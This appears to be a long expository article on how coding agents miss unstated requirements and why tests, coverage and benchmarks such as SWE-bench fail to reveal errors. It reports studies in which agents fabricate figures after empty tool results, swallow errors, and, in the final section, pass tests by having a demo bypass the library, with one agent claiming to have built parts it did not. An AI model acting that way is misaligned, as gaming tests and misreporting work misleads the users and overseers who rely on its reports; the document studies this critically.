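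Both vehicles used an indirect signal to detect whether they were on the ground. At Warsaw, the aircraft was on the runway but the signal was incomplete, while on Mars the signal came before the spacecraft had landed. A designer can make false signals like the one on Mars rarer by requiring more evidence of contact, but that tends to make missed landings like the one at Warsaw more common. To decide how much evidence to require, the designer needs to know how landings happen, including unusual ones.

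### Data without the rare case

Developers and agents often learn about a setting from sample data, which may not include the case that matters. Splitting database text at every comma, as in the earlier request, fails only where a quoted value contains a comma. If one row in 500 has such a value, a random sample of 200 rows contains none about 67% of the time, and the program then handles the whole sample correctly. A larger sample helps only if it comes from the setting where people will use the program, since even a million rows from an accounts office might not include the gene name SEPT2.

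Sometimes the missing fact is what a code or label means. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), agents wrote programs to obtain figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, whose data sets use their own codes for categories. When agents had no description of the codes, 46 of the 71 programs that ran (64.8%) returned a wrong figure without raising an error. When they had one, 23 of 69 did (33.3%), and wrong figures caused by filtering mistakes fell from 39 to four, probably because the agents no longer had to guess what the codes meant.

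Retrying after a failure reduced the rate of silent errors further, but only to about one in five. When the agent retried after a program failed, it reached the exact answer 70% of the time with diagnostic information and 67% of the time without it. Both kinds of retry depend on someone or something noticing the failure, so neither can start when a program runs smoothly but selects the wrong data.

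#### Errors that nobody sees

A crucial fact can also get lost when code catches a failure and carries on without reporting it, which programmers call swallowing an error. Columbia DAPLab, a university research group, found this repeatedly while building more than 15 applications with five coding tools, in tests that ran to November 2025. One application was a journal with a button for an AI-written summary of the day's entry. The coding agent had put in a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key, so the request to the AI service failed. The user saw a stock sentence that began "Today was a good day" and might well have taken it for a summary.

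Swallowed errors can disable the checks meant to catch mistakes. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working agent system in which the code for 67 automatic checks was in one field of a file, but the program that ran them read a different field. For months, the program found nothing there, ran nothing, and recorded 67 passes. The developers found the fault only when they deliberately broke the condition that a new check was meant to verify and the check still passed. Elsewhere in the system, a summary counted failed checks but not crashed ones, so it reported that all was well.

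An agent can also mistake a failed search for evidence that there is nothing to find. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined live data services that return an empty list, with no error, when a query uses a category name that the service doesn't recognise. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended with an empty list. In 41% of these, the agent wrongly told the user that nothing existed, and in 28% it did so without any caution. In 12% it made up a figure. Agents tried a different category name in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of those attempts worked. After "information security", for example, they tried "security" and "infosec", but didn't think of the name that the service used.

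How agents respond to a tool error depends heavily on its form. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) compared refusals of permission with faults that left the data incomplete or garbled. Most agents that invented an answer from faulty data had never retried the request, because they had accepted the data as valid. Those that retried three or more times invented an answer in only 7.0% of cases and admitted failure in 82.2%. When the tool refused permission, agents invented answers 11% to 15% of the time, however often they retried. An incomplete table is easier to mistake for valid data than a refusal is. The agents that retried may have already noticed a problem, so forcing every agent to retry would not necessarily have the same effect.

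### Outcome alignment

In the payment case, the agent could have found the missing fact in the shop's records. Liu and colleagues call the ability to do this *outcome alignment*. An outcome-aligned agent treats the user's instruction as evidence about what the task requires, combines it with what it finds in the project, and satisfies all the requirements while the user still knows only some of them.

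To put this precisely, let x be the state of the project that the agent delivers and let r₁ to rₙ be the requirements, each equal to 1 if x meets it and 0 if not. The outcome is

U(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

which is 1 only if the delivered project meets every requirement. A missing requirement can reach the agent in two ways. The agent can discover it in the project beforehand, or the user can see the damage afterwards and complain. Only the discovery counts as outcome alignment.

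The TiGanEval benchmark has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five requirements, which an agent can work out from the project's code and records or by running experiments. The user's opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, built the first versions from fully specified tasks, and human experts repaired these versions after running agents on them.

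One task asks for a nightly check that the settings of a company's online services still match an approved list. The previous script relied on the servers reporting their settings in the same order every night. That order changed when the company moved some equipment in London, so the script flagged every service as changed and the operator stopped reading its reports. The user explains this and adds that a setting missing from a report is not a confirmed change. The other four requirements appear only in the project's files and in recordings of past runs. For example, a problem that lasts several nights should get only one log entry.

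Each model worked under three conditions:

- *Literal*: the agent receives the incomplete instruction and must treat it as the whole specification.
- *Partial*: the agent receives the same instruction, with a warning that the user may be wrong about causes and advice to investigate the project.
- *Full*: the agent receives that warning and advice along with an instruction that states all five requirements.

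The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each of the eight frontier models met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, within four submissions | Full, first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
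| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

These models scored between 53 and 67 points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. They could do most of the tasks when someone had written the requirements down, so the drop comes from failing to work out what was required. Four smaller models seldom succeeded even with the full instruction.

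The measure is strict, since an agent that meets four out of five requirements scores zero. When requirements are counted individually, GPT-5.6-Sol met 48.8% with the partial instruction and 88.8% with the full one. Across the eight models, the partial instruction lowered the share of requirements met by 23 to 43 percentage points. When advised to investigate, the models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first submission than when they followed the instruction literally.

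The size of the gap also depends on how Liu and colleagues made the tasks. They ran trials to check that the full and partial versions of each task gave different results, and could send tasks back for repair when they did not. The benchmark therefore can't show how often such a gap occurs in ordinary work. The project also always contains enough evidence to settle every requirement, whereas a real shop might keep no payment logs, or the owner might want something that no file records. Liu and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models. The comparison between models is more reliable for the two they ran three times, whose scores had a standard deviation of at most 4.3 points.

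With the partial instruction, the models achieved 56% to 81% of their full-information score on the software engineering tasks, but only 30% to 66% on the research tasks. Software that breaks an unstated requirement often produces something visibly wrong when the agent runs it, but a research project may lack a control or use the wrong range of values even though every program in it runs.

#### What feedback and planning added

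When a submission failed, GPT-5.6-Terra, simulating the user, saw one consequence of the failure, such as a customer being charged twice, and wrote the agent a new message. Agents could submit up to four times. The messages and extra attempts helped every frontier model, but none succeeded as often as it did with full information.

Most of the improvement came from repairing what the user had complained about. Between one submission and the next, the frontier models met at most 17.6% of the remaining unstated requirements before the user mentioned them. The models met 45% of the requirements the user complained about by the next submission and another 15% by the one after. They had not met the other 40% by then, although they met 84% of those when the full instruction stated them.

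A complaint describes one incident, and the agent has to infer the general rule. In one task, the user reports that a program finished reading a response from a website without releasing the connection. The rule is that the program must release the connection exactly once, whether reading finishes, fails or stops halfway. An agent that fixes only the reported case will probably test only that case, so its test will pass.

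The simulated user was designed to mention one problem at a time and never to list requirements it hadn't seen violated. Liu and colleagues checked 150 regenerated messages and found that 96% conveyed what the user had observed and nothing else, so the simulation was consistent. It may not be typical, though, because real users may volunteer more, or describe the problem so badly that the agent learns less.

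They also tested a plan mode on three models, requiring the agent to investigate and write a plan before it could edit anything. The share of tasks that met all five requirements on the first submission stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna, and fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents often stopped exploring too soon and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task. The agents used for comparison had already been advised to investigate, so planning might do more for an agent without that advice.

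#### How agents missed the evidence

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts under the partial instruction, from all twelve models, and gave each one a main cause:

| Main cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent made up a rule and kept to it although the project documented a different one | 25 |
| The agent's own run displayed the violation, but the agent did not fix it | 21 |
| The agent repaired the reported incident and left the general rule unmet | 11 |
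| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same action | 24 |

The first five causes, which account for 72 of the attempts, all involve mishandled evidence. The agent often had the evidence in front of it. In 21 attempts it had displayed the problem itself, whereas the payment example suggests an agent that never opens the logs. Similarly, in the Mars project, a test revealed the false signals two weeks before the engineers went through the code. Giving an agent access to more records would not be enough to prevent this kind of failure. The small models accounted for 14 of the 24 breakdowns in the last row.

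### Missing information and ambiguous information

TiGanEval hides requirements of many kinds together. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of information that a user might fail to supply. The *goal* is the result the user wants, the *context* is the facts needed to produce it (such as which file or data source to use), and the *constraints* are limits on what the agent may do. Each of 48 tasks has a full version and six defective ones, and in each defective version one kind of information is either ambiguous or missing. For a sales report, for instance, the full version names the authoritative source of the figures, the one with ambiguous context refers to "available" sources, and the one with missing context gives no guidance about sources.

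They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's use of tools, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the original task and respected all of its constraints, including any that the defective version left out.

| Version of the task | Completed | Respected constraints | Succeeded | Tokens used (thousands) | Estimated success if the agent's questions had been answered |
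|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 | 3.2% |

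Missing information did more harm than ambiguous information in all three categories. Agents completed the least work when the goals were defective. Defective context reduced success slightly less, but it led agents to use the most tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents used many of these tokens to find and compare possible sources.

Some of these failures were reasonable. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask what the user wanted counted as not completing the task. The last column corrects for this by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version. This correction is optimistic because it assumes that the user's answer would have restored everything missing.

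With this correction, a missing goal does less harm than an ambiguous one, but missing context still does more harm than ambiguous context. This is probably because an agent can hardly start without a goal, so it asks for one, whereas an agent that does not know which source is authoritative can use another one and finish the report.

Missing constraints interfered with the work least. The agents completed 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with full information, but violated a constraint each time they completed one, so their success rate was zero. That result is partly due to the benchmark's design, because an agent can't be expected to obey a prohibition that nobody has mentioned, and AM-Bench, unlike TiGanEval, does not guarantee that the agent could have discovered what was missing. But the estimated success rate with answered questions is still only 3.2%, because the agents had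 so little reason to ask.

Huang and colleagues advise users to state the constraints and the goal before the inputs. This advice helps only users who know the constraints, and the shop owner did not.

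## Why tests miss the difference

Tests of the shop's retry module could miss the double charge in two ways. They might cover too few situations and never include a payment that went through before the reply got lost. Or they might include one, but the test oracle might count the second charge as correct because the tests' author shared the shop owner's mistake. More tests of the same kind can help with the first problem but not the second.

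For *TestPrism* (2026), two experts reviewed 286 failed attempts by AI models to write tests. In 99 of them (34.6%), the tests left out behaviour that mattered. In 143 (50.0%), the tests assessed the program's behaviour incorrectly, and in the other 44 the tests themselves didn't work.

### What 300 passing tests show

The earlier calculation about programs that all behave alike also applies to tests. If a program fails in 1% of uses, the chance that it passes 300 tests drawn independently and at random from those uses is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees 300 passes and no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If all n tests pass, the limit is roughly 3/n.

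A program with a failure rate below 1% can still fail in edge cases that the tests miss. If it fails only in a situation that arises once in 10,000 uses, there is about a 97% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰) that none of the 300 tests contains that situation. The tester would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. Customers who together use the product 100,000 times a day will encounter it about ten times a day. The program can also fail far more often for a small group of users, such as geneticists using Excel, even when its overall failure rate is low.

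The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they seldom do. Developers usually choose test inputs by hand, and 300 variations on one ordinary order reveal less than 300 orders from different customers. Choosing by hand does let developers who know that replies can get lost cover that case with a single test, but they will test for unfamiliar problems only by chance.

Many developers judge how thorough their tests are by *coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. But a line can work for one input and fail for another. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an AI agent had to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, hands a password to a database program. The password has to be text at that point. 25 AI-written solutions passed the official test although they fail when the password is stored as a number. The test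 ran the faulty line in each solution, but it used the password "secret", which is already text.

### When the oracle is wrong

For each use of a program, there is an output that the program produces, an output that the oracle expects and an output that the user wants. If the first differs from the third, then either the program has departed from the oracle or the oracle has departed from the user. It follows that

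P(produced ≠ wanted) ≤ P(produced ≠ expected) + P(expected ≠ wanted)

A run of 300 passes limits the first term on the right to about 1%. It says nothing about the second.

In the earlier request for the maximum of a list that mixes integers, decimals and words, the programmer and the tester both understand "maximum" as the largest number, while the user wants the largest integer. If 40% of the user's lists contain a decimal larger than every integer in the list, the function gives the user a wrong answer 40% of the time. It still passes all 300 tests, and would pass a million more like them, because the tester also expects the largest number.

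The oracle problem has become more pressing because computers can now produce test inputs easily. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that writing checks for intended rather than observed behaviour remains a fundamental challenge. Older test generators such as EvoSuite avoid this challenge by running the program and recording whatever it does as the right answer. Such tests can show that a later change has altered the program's behaviour, but not that the original behaviour was wrong.

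### What agent-written tests check

Some tests have almost no oracle. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined the test code in 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. For each test file in a pull request, they combined all the added lines into one piece of test code. They then sorted the resulting 86,156 pieces by the kind of check they contained. The examples in the table apply their categories to the retry module.

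| Strength | Kind of check | Example for the retry module |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | Run the module and check nothing |
| Weak | Something exists | The module returned a receipt |
| Weak | True or false only | The "paid" flag is true |
| Weak | A call took place | The module contacted the stand-in for the payment company |
| Weak | Matches a stored snapshot | The output is the same as in an earlier run |
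| Strong | Compares a value | The total charged is £40 |
| Strong | Error, contents or type | An expired card produces the right error |
| Strong | Two or more strong kinds | The total is £40, and an expired card produces the right error |

Under this definition, a *strong oracle* compares the output with an expected value, checks for a particular error, content or type, or combines such checks. The remaining 80.2% of the pieces had a weak oracle or none.

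That figure probably makes the tests look worse than they were. The classification doesn't account for tests that would reveal a fault by crashing. Also, when an agent edits an existing test file, the lines it adds may contain no check while the rest of the file contains several. New files are a fairer measure because all of their contents are visible. Among those, the share with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure depends heavily on one agent. All five agents were at work between December 2024 and July 2025, and their successors may test differently.

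The type of task the agents were working on made some difference. Strong oracles appeared in 18.2% of the pieces from work on new features, compared with 25.6% for bug fixes and 24.9% for testing tasks. Banik and colleagues infer that people get more meaningful checks when they explicitly make verification part of the task.

They classified the checks by their form, so an oracle they classed as strong may still be wrong. For example, with the mistaken stand-in described earlier, the retry module will pass a seemingly suitable check that the total charged is £40, even though the total in the shop will be £80.

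### One misreading in both the code and the tests

A programmer who misreads a request bases both the code and the tests' expected answers on the same misreading, so the two agree and the tests pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an article about software built by agents, compares this to the correlated failures that the computer scientists Knight and Leveson described, in which two products of one interpretation fail on the same inputs.

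A hypothetical calculation shows how much it could help to have a second reader write the tests. Suppose a request has two possible readings, and any one reader picks the wrong one 20% of the time. Suppose also that the tests always include an input on which the two readings give different results, so a poor choice of inputs is never why they miss a mistake. The table compares the outcomes of 1,000 requests when the tests come from the programmer's own reading and when they come from a second reader whose mistakes are independent of the programmer's.

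| | Tests from the same reading | Tests from an independent reader |
|---|---|---|
| Code right, tests pass | 800 | 640 |
| Code right, tests fail | 0 | 160 |
| Code wrong, tests fail | 0 | 160 |
| Code wrong, tests pass | 200 | 40 |

Tests based on the programmer's own reading of the request catch none of the 200 misreadings. The independent reader's tests catch 160 of them, and the share of passing programs that are wrong falls from 20% to about 6% (40 out of 680). But the second reader also misreads 160 requests that the programmer understood, so half of the 320 failures come from incorrect tests. Someone has to check with the user to identify which failures those are.

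Real readers are seldom fully independent. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both are wrong is

0.04 + 0.16ρ

which rises from 4% when ρ is 0 to 20% when ρ is 1. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this reasoning to an AI model that reviews code from a model of the same family. The two have much of their training in common, so the chance that both miss a mistake comes close to the chance that one does.

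Even readers who have never met will make some of the same mistakes, because some requests are more misleading than others. Suppose nobody misreads half of all requests, and each reader misreads 40% of the rest. Each reader still misreads 20% of requests overall, but both misread the same request 8% of the time, double the 4% expected if their mistakes were independent. A second reader doesn't help if a request gives no hint of what the user wants.

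A second AI model is likely to be a poor substitute for an independent reader. In the DevIntent experiment, two models from different companies shared many of their wrong guesses. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs which failed different tests often had the same underlying fault, and that particular models kept repeating the same faulty reasoning. Comparing only the failed tests would have made the programs look more independent than they were.

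#### Tests written before and after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the damage done when a model has already seen the code. They used five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and programming exercises from three public collections. Each model wrote ten solutions per exercise. For each exercise, the researchers chose the hardest-to-catch solution among those that failed at least one official test but no more than half of them.

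The models then wrote tests, either by continuing a conversation in which they appeared to have just written the faulty code or by starting a new one with only the description of the exercise. A test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program failed it and the official solution passed it.

Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. A model given both the code and the description did hardly better than one given only the code, so it seems to have relied on the code rather than the description to judge what was correct. Telling the models to reason step by step, or to check their tests afterwards, did not eliminate the difference. When told to check its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but detected fewer faults.

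Running more of the code does not explain the extra detections, since average coverage was above 95% for every model under both arrangements. Tests written from the description alone often exposed fewer differences between the faulty program and the official solution, but they were more likely to have the right expected answer. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that better checks led to the extra detections, though they did not measure the quality of the checks directly.

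Writing tests from the description is clearly better, but those tests still missed three faults in four. Some of those faults were probably coding slips rather than misreadings of the exercise, so the experiment does not measure misreading alone. The researchers also left out the faults that were easiest to catch, and none of the five models was among the strongest available.

Coverage is a poor guide to how many bugs a set of tests will catch when a model wrote the tests from faulty code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found only a weak correlation in that case, compared with at best a moderate or strong one when models wrote the tests from correct code. A developer cannot know beforehand whether the code is correct.

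The strongest agents also rely too much on their own tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests on the same project and checked each result with hidden tests. The agents reported a request as complete once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. For nine of the ten, the most common mistake was breaking something unrelated to the request. An agent that overlooks part of a program while writing the code is unlikely to think of it while writing the tests. Mistakes were rare on any one request, but after a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often because it built on broken code.

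### Solutions that passed and behaved differently

Tests written by the original developers avoid this dependence on the agent, and several well-known benchmarks use them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, an agent receives a project and a report of a problem, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs hidden tests, most of which the developers wrote with their own fix.

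In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined the 877 patches that passed these tests from three AI tools, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. Each tool passed the tests on between 53% and 62% of the tasks, and newer agents have long since superseded all three.

The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed with their fix. The researchers first ran all of each project's tests, and on average 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed. The researchers then used their own method, PatchDiff, in which an AI model writes a test that one of two patches passes and the other fails. It found that the AI's patch behaved differently from the developers' fix in 29.6% of cases.

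One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. Creating an ordinary point could produce the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when the user had switched automatic evaluation off. The developers corrected the check for imaginary coordinates, but CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This fixed the reported error, but it also let users create points with imaginary coordinates, which the library is supposed to reject. The tests still passed because none of them tried to create such a point with evaluation off.

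A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the correct behaviour was unclear from the problem report. In one case, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures and load them again. The AI's patch left a figure without its drawing canvas after loading, while the developers' fix kept the canvas available. The report described only the error, so either behaviour could satisfy it.

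From these results, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong and that the tools' scores were about six percentage points too high. They used a small sample and counted none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong. Better tests could settle such cases only after someone had decided what users should get.

A later study by Yu and colleagues looked at stronger agents and found more errors. They had AI models write tests for code that the original tests missed, then invent plausible but wrong patches and write more tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the 30 leading entries on SWE-bench Verified. The top entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. These agents are no longer current either. Yu and colleagues used the developers' fix as the standard for the new tests, so some rejected patches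 may have been acceptable alternatives, although the method included a step to loosen overly specific tests.

### Tests that reject correct work

A failed test shows that the program and the oracle disagree, and the oracle may be the one that is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

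- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of one particular solution. For a task about the code checker Pylint, the tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. A correct solution that used another name failed at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for things the description did not request. One SymPy task described a single problem with a function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
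- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because models failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It still means that at least 16% of all 500 tasks were faulty, even though three engineers had screened each one before release. The year before, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had estimated the share at 5% to 10%, based on an inspection of 40 tasks that none of five leading entries could solve.

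Passing an unfair test can be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of Django had introduced it. Its training data probably included the published software.

#### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in place of SWE-bench Verified. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. There were four main kinds of fault:

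- Overly strict tests require details of one solution that the instructions do not mention.
- Underspecified instructions omit something that the tests require and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading instructions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests make agents look better than they are. The other three faults can make correct or reasonable work fail.

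An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could access the project and run its tests investigated each task several times. A researcher then made the final judgement and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

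The two reviews sometimes disagreed about what was wrong. The engineers named low-coverage tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. But "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict for any task in the suspicious group. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

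#### Loosening the tests

Engineers' reviews are expensive, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes an attempt to find overly strict tests automatically. Two AI models read each task's instructions and tests, and the task was flagged if both judged that the tests would reject some reasonable, correct solution. The method flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks already classified by people or earlier results, it caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. But these were mostly clear cases, and the sound ones all came from SWE-bench Verified.

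In one flagged task, a Django form crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The description requires only that the form stop crashing, but the test passes only if the form returns exactly "0-0-0". A solution that returns what the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The developers' fix still had to pass the loosened tests, and the unrepaired program still had to fail them. The researchers then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 61% passed. Some of these patches were probably wrong, since looser tests also let more incorrect patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen sound tests, 29% of the failed patches passed, and several of those they inspected had missed a case related to the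 reported one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these patches that should have passed.

Another way to check whether a test is fair is to give the task's instructions to a second reader. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults in SWE-Bench Pro. After they corrected a task's instructions, another engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution, wrote a program from the new text alone. The correction went into the benchmark only if that program passed the hidden tests. In one such task, agents had followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". The corrected instructions require the name without ".app".

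Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 141 of these, the main fault was that the tests enforced a requirement the instructions did not state. In another 247, the main fault was in the grading programs or the computer set-up. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained. The repairs cannot explain the whole difference from the 80.3% that OpenAI had reported, because the model, the set of tasks and the grading had all changed.

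## When passing the tests becomes the goal

SWE-bench and its successors hide the grading tests until the agent has finished. Outside these benchmarks, programmers and coding agents usually run the tests, see which ones fail, change the code and run the tests again. If an agent can run the tests that will decide its grade, each failure shows it what to fix next. A requirement that no test measures never produces a failure, so the agent can neglect it without lowering its score.

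### A table that worked in the demo

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes an experiment at Microsoft that shows what agents neglect. The agents had to rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, the interface components that Microsoft uses in products such as Teams. The original table works with React, a toolkit for building web applications, and the new version had to work with another toolkit, Angular. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move around with the arrow keys.

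The task was to write a *library*, meaning parts that other programmers can build into their own applications, and the instructions ruled out "monolithic demos". The original React code served as the specification, so an agent could check it when unsure how the table should behave.

For grading, the researchers used 222 tests that operate the table in a web browser, for example by clicking a column header. The original passes all of them. A library can't appear in a browser by itself, so the tests run on a *demo*, a small application built to display the library's table.

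The experiment had three conditions:

- *No tests*: the agent checks its work however it likes and stops when it is satisfied. The researchers run the 222 tests afterwards.
- *Tests with a warning*: the agent can run the tests whenever it wants. It sees each test's name and whether it passed, but not the test's code. The instructions tell it to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal".
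- *Tests without the warning*: the agent can run the same tests, but the instructions omit that advice. They tell the agent to finish when the tests pass and it has covered what the task requires.

Both agents used GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task three times under each condition, for 18 runs in total. The last column of the table counts how many of four important parts the finished library did not supply to the demo.

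| Condition | Model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Parts not supplied by the library, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
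| Tests without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents stopped with between 33 and 74 behaviours missing or wrong. They had written their own tests, but these checked pieces of code separately, and no agent tried out the table in a browser as a person would. One considered an automated browser test but decided its existing tests were enough. With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222.

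### Disabling the library

A high score does not show that the library works, because the demo might be doing the library's job. The researchers therefore audited the code for row selection, sorting, column resizing and arrow-key navigation. They gave each part one of three verdicts, which amount to the following:

- *Connected*: the demo calls the library's code for this part.
- *Bypassed*: the library has code for this part, but the demo contains its own version and never calls the library's.
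- *Missing*: the library has no code that does this job, and only the demo can do it.

Seven of the 11 runs with near-perfect scores had at least one part bypassed or missing. Of the 44 parts in those 11 runs, 12 were bypassed and eight were missing. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library. It scored 221, and the agent's closing message listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" among the things it had built.

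The researchers confirmed the audit by *ablation*, disabling one component to see what stops working. They replaced a library function with one that does nothing and reran the tests. Two runs had each scored 222, including all 29 column-resizing tests. In the Claude run, disabling the library's resizing function made 12 of the 29 tests fail. In the GPT-5.5 run, all 29 still passed because the demo used its own resizing function.

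Disabling the library's code did not change the test results for any of the 12 bypassed parts. When the researchers disabled three connected parts for comparison, tests failed each time. A programmer who installed the library from that GPT-5.5 run would get a resizing function that might work, but the 29 passes are not evidence either way.

The agents also dropped good practices that the tests did not measure. All three Claude runs without access to the tests included the file needed to publish an Angular library and 10 or 11 files of the agent's own tests. None of the six runs with access included either, even though four of them had a fully connected library.

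### Differences between the agents

Claude Opus 4.7 kept every part connected in all three runs where the instructions included the warning, and in one of the three without it. In all five runs where GPT-5.5 used the tests, at least three of the four parts were bypassed or missing, with or without the warning.

In its remaining run, GPT-5.5 could have used the tests but didn't. It opened the testing tool's help page once, built a library in about nine minutes, reviewed it and stopped. The result was much like those from the runs without tests, with a score of 161 and all four parts connected. Ma and colleagues conclude that using the tests, not merely having them available, leads agents to neglect the library. This conclusion is plausible but rests on one short run.

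Eighteen runs of one task can't establish how common the problem is, and Ma and colleagues leave that question open. Even the effect of the warning on Claude is uncertain, because an agent that went wrong 63% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of three clean runs in a row.

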